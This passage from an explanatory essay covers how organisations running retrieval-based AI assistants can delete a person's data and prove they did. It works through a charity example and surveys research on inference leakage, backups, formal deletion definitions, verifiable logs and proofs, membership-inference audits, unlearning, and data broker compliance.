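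Even when perfect lineage identifies everything derived from a deleted record, the records that remain can still imply what it said. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by writing 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that implied them, such as bookings and dinner plans. The researchers then deleted every message that stated a secret and everything derived from it. In a store that kept messages word for word, the assistant's rate of correct answers fell from over 90% to between 57% and 60%. But when the researchers gave the model the surviving evidence directly, it inferred 96% to 99% of the secrets. An assistant's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

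In the next test, a model chose ten more messages to delete from a list of twenty. Five well-chosen deletions would always have been enough to protect the secret, but the remaining evidence still revealed between 39% and 76% of the secrets across the systems tested. The search that produced the list often missed messages connected to the secret by a chain of names rather than by similar wording.

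Whether this counts as a failure depends on the request. Ben's and Chloe's notes together imply what was in Amina's, but they should be kept after she opts out because they are about the landlord and came from other people. If several notes together reveal Amina's illness, however, they are her personal data even if none mentions it. The charity can't find those notes through lineage, because none was made from hers, so it has to look for them the way it looks for other mentions of her.

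### Saved answers, logs and backups

Saved answers are the simplest to deal with. If the charity recorded which notes were in the context for each answer, it can delete every answer whose context included Amina's. If it didn't, it can empty the whole cache, and the only loss is the time needed to answer those questions again. Logs are harder because people keep them for a reason. Logging each retrieved note's ID number instead of its text would leave much less of Amina's complaint to remove, although the questions and answers may still mention her.

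Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) point out in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* that a deletion also has to reach outside services that process the data, and that many system components have no command for deleting one person's records. Earlier work they cite found that deleting data immediately slowed two popular databases by up to 20%. Google Cloud promises to erase all copies within 180 days of a request.

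During such a period, restoring a backup would bring back Amina's note, its embedding and every summary made from it. The charity therefore needs to keep a list of deletions separately from the backups and repeat those deletions after any restore. The list can identify notes by number, so it doesn't have to include their text.

Encryption makes it possible to delete data from backups without opening them. In LinEra, a system built by Ameur and colleagues, each note has its own key, and the key to a summary is computed partly from the keys to its sources. When the charity destroys the key to Amina's note, the summary of all three notes also becomes unreadable, in the live system and in every backup, and nobody has to find the copies. The charity then writes a new summary from Ben's and Chloe's notes.

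Destroying a key protects only data that was encrypted before anyone copied it. Chakraborttii and colleagues criticise index rebuilding because an attacker might have copied the old file first, but an attacker who had copied unencrypted embeddings could still read them after a key was destroyed. The old keys must not be in the backups either, and ordinary deletion isn't enough to remove them. *Ghost Vectors* reports that keys deleted from a SQLite database could still be recovered from its unused space, as Ameur and colleagues found with messages.

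## Can an organisation prove that opted-out data was not used?

Even if the charity has erased Amina's note and everything it made from it, Amina has only the charity's word for this. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, point out that an organisation can't in general prove deletion to a user, because it could have made a secret copy. They mention exceptions, such as an organisation with too little storage for an extra copy, but a charity's notes are small enough to fit on a memory stick.

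The charity can still prove narrower claims, for example that a particular search used an index without her note. It mainly needs evidence about the period since she opted out, because earlier answers may have used her note lawfully.

### Three definitions of deletion

Garg and colleagues compare two worlds. In one, Amina gives the charity her note and later has it deleted. In the other, she never contacts the charity. Deletion succeeds if nobody can tell the two worlds apart by examining everything in the charity's memory together with everything other people have received from it. Formally, for any test D that outputs 0 or 1:

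| P(D = 1 in the first world) − P(D = 1 in the second) | ≤ ε

Here ε is small enough to ignore.

This definition is stricter than the never-stored comparison, because a copy of Amina's note in an archive would violate it even if the assistant never searched the archive. An answer containing her complaint, which the charity had sent to the council before she opted out, would also violate it, because in the second world the council would never have received the complaint. Garg and colleagues accept this consequence, and offer a weaker version for organisations that share data only with recipients who will delete it too.

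Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, consider the definition too strict for any service through which people learn about each other, such as a public bulletin board. Their alternative, deletion-as-control, lets an organisation use data freely until the person asks for deletion. It works like this:

1. Amina gives the charity her note, other people send it messages, and she has her note deleted. The charity's memory is then in some final state.
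2. A fresh copy of the charity's system receives the other people's messages, exactly as they sent them, but nothing from Amina.
3. The charity complies if some set of random choices would bring the copy to the same final state, and those choices look almost as likely as ordinary random ones.

If the council wrote back quoting Amina's complaint, its letter would be among the messages in step 2, so the charity could keep it. The law may not allow this, however, because the letter is still Amina's personal data.

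*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) also separates deletion from secrecy. According to Cohen and colleagues, its definition lets an organisation keep any information about Amina that other people have already seen. Under that definition, a bulletin board that tracked its readers would never have to delete a post that somebody had read.

| Definition | Everyday claim | If the council has already received her complaint |
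|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | "It is as if you had never given us your data" | The charity fails, unless it uses the weaker version and the council deletes its copy |
| Cohen and colleagues | "We have stopped using your data, though others may still have it" | The charity must delete its own copy |
| Godin and Lamontagne | "We keep nothing about you that others haven't seen" | The charity can keep the complaint |

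The middle claim is closest to what the charity can realistically promise. But all three definitions describe how a system should work, and proving that a design meets one doesn't prove that the charity runs that design. Garg and colleagues assume an honest organisation that wants to check its own system, but Amina needs evidence that would still be convincing if the charity were careless or dishonest.

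### Retrieval logs and signed records

The simplest evidence is a log of which chunks were in the model's context for each answer since Amina opted out. If none of hers appear, the log supports the claim that the model never received them. The log takes little storage, because each entry needs only a few ID numbers. However, Amina has to trust the charity to log every answer and not change old entries.

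Software can expose later changes to a log by storing in each entry a hash of the previous one. Changing an entry then changes every hash after it. If the charity sends the latest hash to an outside body each night, it can't rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. The hashes don't show that the log was complete to begin with, but if the charity rents its model, the provider's bill gives an independent count of calls. If the charity logged 9,000 calls and paid for 9,400, it should be able to explain the other 400.

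A complete log would still miss Ben's remark about "Ameena" if nobody had linked it to Amina. It would also miss her complaint where it appears in a summary that has its own ID number.

Kapelinski and Kreutz, in *RAGtrap*, describe software that documents where each chunk came from by signing a record when the chunk enters the store. The record includes the chunk's ID, its address, who supplied it, the time and a hash of its exact text. Anyone with the public key can check that nobody has altered the record since. A separate index lists each supplier's chunks, so the software can delete them all and refuse anything further from that supplier.

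RAGtrap is designed to remove text planted by attackers. In a test on 206 documents with planted passages, deleting by supplier removed all 618 planted chunks and no others. Deleting whole documents would also have removed 672 harmless chunks. The perfect result is weak evidence about real records, because the researchers assigned the suppliers themselves from existing labels. The time and storage measurements are more useful. Signing took about 56 microseconds per chunk, and the records for a million chunks took up 575 MB, which even a small charity could afford to store.

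The software can also look up who supplied a passage, but only if the text matches exactly. It traced 99% of planted passages from their stored text, but only 50% when each passage had a one-in-two chance of being altered. If Amina's complaint appeared in an answer with one comma changed, the lookup would return nothing.

A more basic weakness of these records as proof of non-use is that Kapelinski and Kreutz assume a trusted operator, who holds the signing key. A dishonest charity could sign a false record, or add text to the store by another route without creating a record. The records also file text under its supplier, even if it is about someone else, so Ben's remark about Amina would appear under Ben.

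### Replaying past answers

An auditor could rerun the question behind an answer generated after the opt-out, using the logged chunks, model version and settings. If the same answer comes out, those inputs were enough to produce it. The rerun takes about as much compute as the original answer, plus storage for old versions of the index.

Suppose the charity had secretly added Amina's note to a context that already contained Ben's and Chloe's. The assistant would have named Rook Properties either way, so the replay would match. Replay and attribution scores can expose a hidden input only if that input changed the answer.

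A mismatch doesn't prove cheating either, because the model's provider may have updated or withdrawn the version that the charity used, and some systems give slightly different answers each time.

### Proving that an entry is absent

A cryptographic commitment lets the charity fix the contents of an index without revealing them. The charity computes a short code from the whole index and publishes it. If it later presents different contents, their code won't match the published one.

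A common method is a Merkle tree. Software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which is the published code. To prove that an entry is in the index, the charity reveals it along with one hash from each level of the tree. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes.

The charity can also prove that a note is absent from the list if the entries are in order of ID number. If Amina's note was number 1042, the charity can show that 1041 and 1043 are next to each other, which leaves no room for 1042. With 32-byte hashes, the proof needs at most about 1.3 kB of hashes. But someone has to check that the whole list is in order, or the charity could hide number 1042 at the end.

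Such a proof covers only the entry's number, so it would still be valid if the charity had stored the same text again as number 2077. Ordering entries by a hash of their text would catch an exact copy but not one with a changed comma. Ordering them by person would be more useful to Amina, because the charity could prove that no entry carried her tag, although this would not cover untagged mentions of her. The charity might also publish the code for one index while its assistant searches another.

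### Proving how a search ran

Zero-knowledge proofs address that last problem by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to vector search. The system commits to each version of a collection. When a client challenges a result, the system proves that the published search method produces exactly that result from the committed version, without revealing the rest of the collection.

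V3DB searches within groups of similar embeddings, which makes the proof easier, but the search can miss good matches in other groups. *Atlas*, a search system by Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, instead produces proofs for HNSW graphs. It is unrelated to the paper of the same name on agents' records. For a million embeddings, a proof took 0.8 seconds to create and 40 milliseconds to check, and its size was 16.5 kB. For 100 million embeddings, creating a proof took 2 seconds. The tests used a server with 96 processor cores and 768 GB of memory, and the preparation also used a high-end graphics processor.

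If the charity combined such a proof with proof that Amina's entry was absent from the same index, it could show her that a particular search ran without that entry, and she wouldn't have to see anyone else's notes. Three gaps would remain:

- **The index may be badly built.** Avramov and colleagues prove that the search ran correctly on the committed graph, not that the graph is sound. If nothing in the graph linked to Ben's note, the search could never find it, but the proof would still be valid.
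- **The text may not match the entry.** The committed tables hold ID numbers, embeddings and links. Without a further commitment to the text itself, the charity could give the model Amina's complaint under Ben's number.
- **The model may receive something else.** A correct search doesn't show that the charity passed only the search results to the model.

Proofs of inference can close the last gap by showing that a committed model produced the answer from a particular context, but they are much slower. In 2024, the zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer systems are probably faster, but proving every answer from a leading model still looks impractical.

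The charity could instead produce proofs for only a random sample of its answers. If 1% of its answers secretly used Amina's note, an auditor who checked 300 random answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. For this to work, the charity must commit to the index, context and text of every answer before it knows which ones the auditor will choose.

Secure hardware is another option. Onyx, which Avramov and colleagues mention, runs the search in a protected part of a processor, and the hardware attests to which software is running. This avoids slow proofs but requires trust in the hardware and its maker. Even a complete set of proofs would cover only the assistant that produced them. It wouldn't reveal a second assistant, a copy on someone's laptop or anything the model learned about Amina in training.

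Most small charities would do better to let an independent auditor inspect the store and rerun some searches. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when no outsider is allowed to see the notes.

### Testing the system from outside

If the assistant were open to the public, Amina could test it herself. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *S-RAG*, developed an audit for people who want to know whether a RAG system has their text in its store. It works as follows:

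1. The auditor builds a practice RAG system and puts only some of a collection of texts in its store.
2. For each text, the auditor gives the system the first half and asks it to continue. The auditor records how likely the system finds the true next word at the hardest points in the second half.
3. A classifier learns how these probabilities differ between stored and unstored texts.
4. The auditor repeats step 2 on the real system with the person's text, and the classifier gives a verdict.

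The method relies on the search finding the full text from its first half, because the model can then easily predict the remaining words. The table compares its accuracy with that of asking the system whether the text is in its store. The tests used Llama 3 8B with patient-doctor conversations and Reddit travel posts. The defences were an instruction to summarise without repeating the retrieved text, and software that rewrote each question before the search.

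| Method and text | No defence | Instruction | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-RAG, medical | 94.1% | 83.6% | 88.5% |
| S-RAG, travel | 86.2% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| Asking directly, medical | 74.2% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Asking directly, travel | 74.1% | 55.1% | 53.9% |

With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, S-RAG was 95.7% accurate on the medical texts and 86.3% on the travel posts. Testing one sentence took about 123,000 input tokens but cost only 2 cents. The auditor also needs the model's word probabilities, which many public assistants don't reveal. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes a newer attack that uses five questions and doesn't need a practice system.

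A positive result is less conclusive than these figures suggest. Half of the texts in the tests were in the store. Suppose only 1 in 100 organisations still has a person's text after claiming to have deleted it, and the test is wrong 5.9% of the time in each direction. Then only about 14% of positive results would be correct. Zeng and colleagues have shown that the audit is a good way to choose which organisations to investigate, but one positive result wouldn't prove that the charity had lied.

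### Can a test prove that a model trained on someone's data?

S-RAG is membership inference applied to a document store. For training data, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such tests usually can't provide proof. To be convincing, a test needs a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag a model that hadn't trained on the data. Measuring this rate requires otherwise identical models trained without that data. An outsider doesn't know what else was in the training set, and retraining a large model many times would be far too expensive.

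Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests they studied often flagged items as training data when they only resembled something in the training set. If a model had trained on Ben's complaint about Rook Properties, a test might wrongly flag Amina's similar one. They conclude that the tests can find groups of similar data that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which item in the group it trained on. An organisation could use this to discredit an auditor in court.

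Zhang and colleagues describe three sounder methods. The first is to extract the data itself from the model. The second is to publish a random text, called a canary. Suppose Amina wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence, each with a different random code, and published one chosen at random. A model that was not trained on the published version would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability. The third is to watermark the data. *WARD* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2025) applies watermarks to RAG, so that the owner of a collection can test whether someone else's system is using it.

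Canaries and watermarks only help people who added them before sharing their data. Amina could hardly have put a random code in a conversation with a caseworker.

### Why finding nothing is not enough

Sound membership tests limit how often data is wrongly flagged as used. To prove non-use, a test would instead have to almost never miss a case in which the organisation used the data, and it would have to cover every way of using it.

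S-RAG looks for a text that the search can find from its opening words. It could miss Amina's complaint if the charity had stored only a summary, split the note differently or hidden the probabilities. The charity could also apply a filter for public users but not for its own staff. The published miss rates don't cover these cases. A negative result is therefore reasonable evidence that her original text wasn't available to that account on that day, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the charity's systems.

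### Verifying that a model has unlearned something

A finished model's weights don't reveal whose data went into them, so inspecting the model doesn't solve the problem. Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that this also rules out checking unlearning from the final model. Training adjusts the weights using the average effect of small batches of data, and a batch without Amina's data can have almost the same effect as one with it. Training histories with and without her data can therefore lead to the same weights. Even an honest developer can't prove unlearning by showing the final model, because a dishonest one could present the same weights with a false history in which it never used her data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers this as a way for a model owner to rebut the result of a membership test.

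Any proof would therefore have to cover the training process. The developer could commit to its training data before training, and an auditor could rerun randomly chosen training steps. An outsider would still have to trust that the developer deployed the audited model.

Thudi and colleagues also object to definitions that let a developer do nothing and claim to have unlearned the data. Cohen and colleagues disagree, because if one person's data has almost no effect on a model, there is almost nothing to remove. Differential privacy can guarantee that the effect is this small.

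### A limit on influence is not exclusion

Differential privacy's limit of e^ε on one person's influence can apply to a RAG system's answers as well as to training. The software divides the notes into groups, with each person's notes in only one group. The model predicts the next word of the answer separately for each group. The software then counts the predictions for each word, adds random noise to the counts and picks the word with the highest resulting count. Amina's notes can change only one group's prediction.

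The protection weakens as the system answers more questions. If each word has an ε of 0.1 and the limits add up, a 50-word answer has an ε of 5, and Amina's note could make some answers up to 148 times as likely without breaking the guarantee. More careful accounting gives a tighter limit, but that limit still grows with every word and every answer that uses her data.

This approach is also a poor fit for the charity's work. If 20 of 25 groups propose "Rook", the noise rarely changes the result. But if Amina is the only tenant who has complained, the noise can outweigh her group's proposal, and she may be the tenant who most needs help. Ben's and Chloe's notes might also be in different groups, in which case the model could never combine them.

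Cohen and colleagues show that a developer can train a model with differential privacy, delete the training data, ignore all later deletion requests, and still satisfy their definition. The developer of a RAG system can't delete the notes in this way because the system needs them for every answer. If the developer ignored Amina's deletion request, her note would stay in the store and the software would keep reading it. If she has withdrawn consent for that, it doesn't matter that her note barely affects the answers.

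Even if everyone whose data trained a differentially private model opted out, the developer could keep a model that worked as well as before. Cohen and colleagues accept this for ordinary requests, but not when a company obtained the data improperly. They cite the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum, an early case of a regulator making a company give up the benefit of such data. They argue that differential privacy shouldn't protect a company from such an order.

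### Keeping evidence about deleted data

The charity needs records to show that it honoured Amina's opt-out, but those records may contain the data she wants erased. Under the definition by Garg and colleagues, the charity couldn't even keep a record that it had deleted something. They suggest a variant that lets an organisation keep a record of the deletion but not of the content, which better suits a charity that must account for what it did.

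The conflict mostly concerns old records. If the exclusion worked, the logs from after the opt-out, which the charity needs most, contain none of Amina's data. The charity can keep those logs and erase her text from the earlier ones, but it then can't replay or fully explain old answers that used her note. If Amina wants to know which answers those were, she should ask before requesting erasure.

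The charity also needs a record of the deletion, with the date of the request, the ID numbers of the entries and what it did with each. Adding an ordinary hash of Amina's note would be risky, because someone could hash likely sentences, such as "Rook Properties ignored repairs", until one matched. A safer method is to hash the note together with a long random number, give Amina the number and a copy of the note, and erase both from the charity's systems. Nobody else can then test guesses against the hash, but in a dispute she can prove which text it came from.

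Tamper-proof logs make deletion harder unless the charity plans for it. A RAGtrap signature covers the supplier's identity, so removing Amina's name from a record would invalidate the signature. The charity could avoid this by signing a random code for each supplier and storing the list that links codes to names separately. In a log where each entry contains a hash of the previous one, erasing an entry breaks the chain. If the chain contains only hashes of the text combined with random numbers, the charity can erase the text and the numbers without breaking the chain.

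If the exception for legal claims lets the charity keep more records, the charity should block the assistant's access to them and set a date for deleting them.

### What people can check today

Most people who opt out receive none of this evidence. For example, an ordinary person can find out little from California's data brokers, which buy and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with.

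For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one researcher asked 454 registered brokers for a copy of her personal information, and 43% never replied. The team chose access requests over deletion requests because a broker could claim without proof that it had deleted data, whether or not it had any.

In a follow-up study, *Let My Data Go*, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026) tested deletion and opt-out requests by sending them in the names of two invented people. Of the 322 brokers that received a deletion request, 70% never reported the outcome. Some of these brokers may have treated the confirmation page on their website as a reply, but that page often doesn't show whether the broker has deleted anything.

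About 2.5% of the brokers answered the deletion request incorrectly, for example by claiming to have deleted the data of someone who had never existed. A real person could not have known that such a confirmation was meaningless. Three brokers started sending marketing emails to the invented people, and one attached records about real people to its confirmation.

Of the 66 brokers that found no data for the opt-out request, 11 added the invented person to a list of people who had opted out. This is a sensible way to avoid selling someone's data in future, even though the broker then holds a record of a person it previously knew nothing about.

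The study measured how brokers replied, but because the two people were invented, the researchers couldn't check whether any broker would have deleted real data. Some brokers may have ignored the requests because they looked fake. Sending the requests was slow, taking about 25 hours for the deletion requests and 20 for the opt-outs.

California residents can use a single website, DROP, to send a deletion request to every registered data broker at once. Brokers had to start processing these requests on 1 August 2026, but they have up to 45 days to collect each request and another 45 to act on it. As of mid-November 2026, it was unclear how well the system worked. Regular independent audits become compulsory in 2028.

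Until then, van Kempen and colleagues suggest that researchers follow real deletion requests with access requests to see what the brokers still have. This would catch a broker that forgot to delete someone's data, but not one that kept the data and denied having it.
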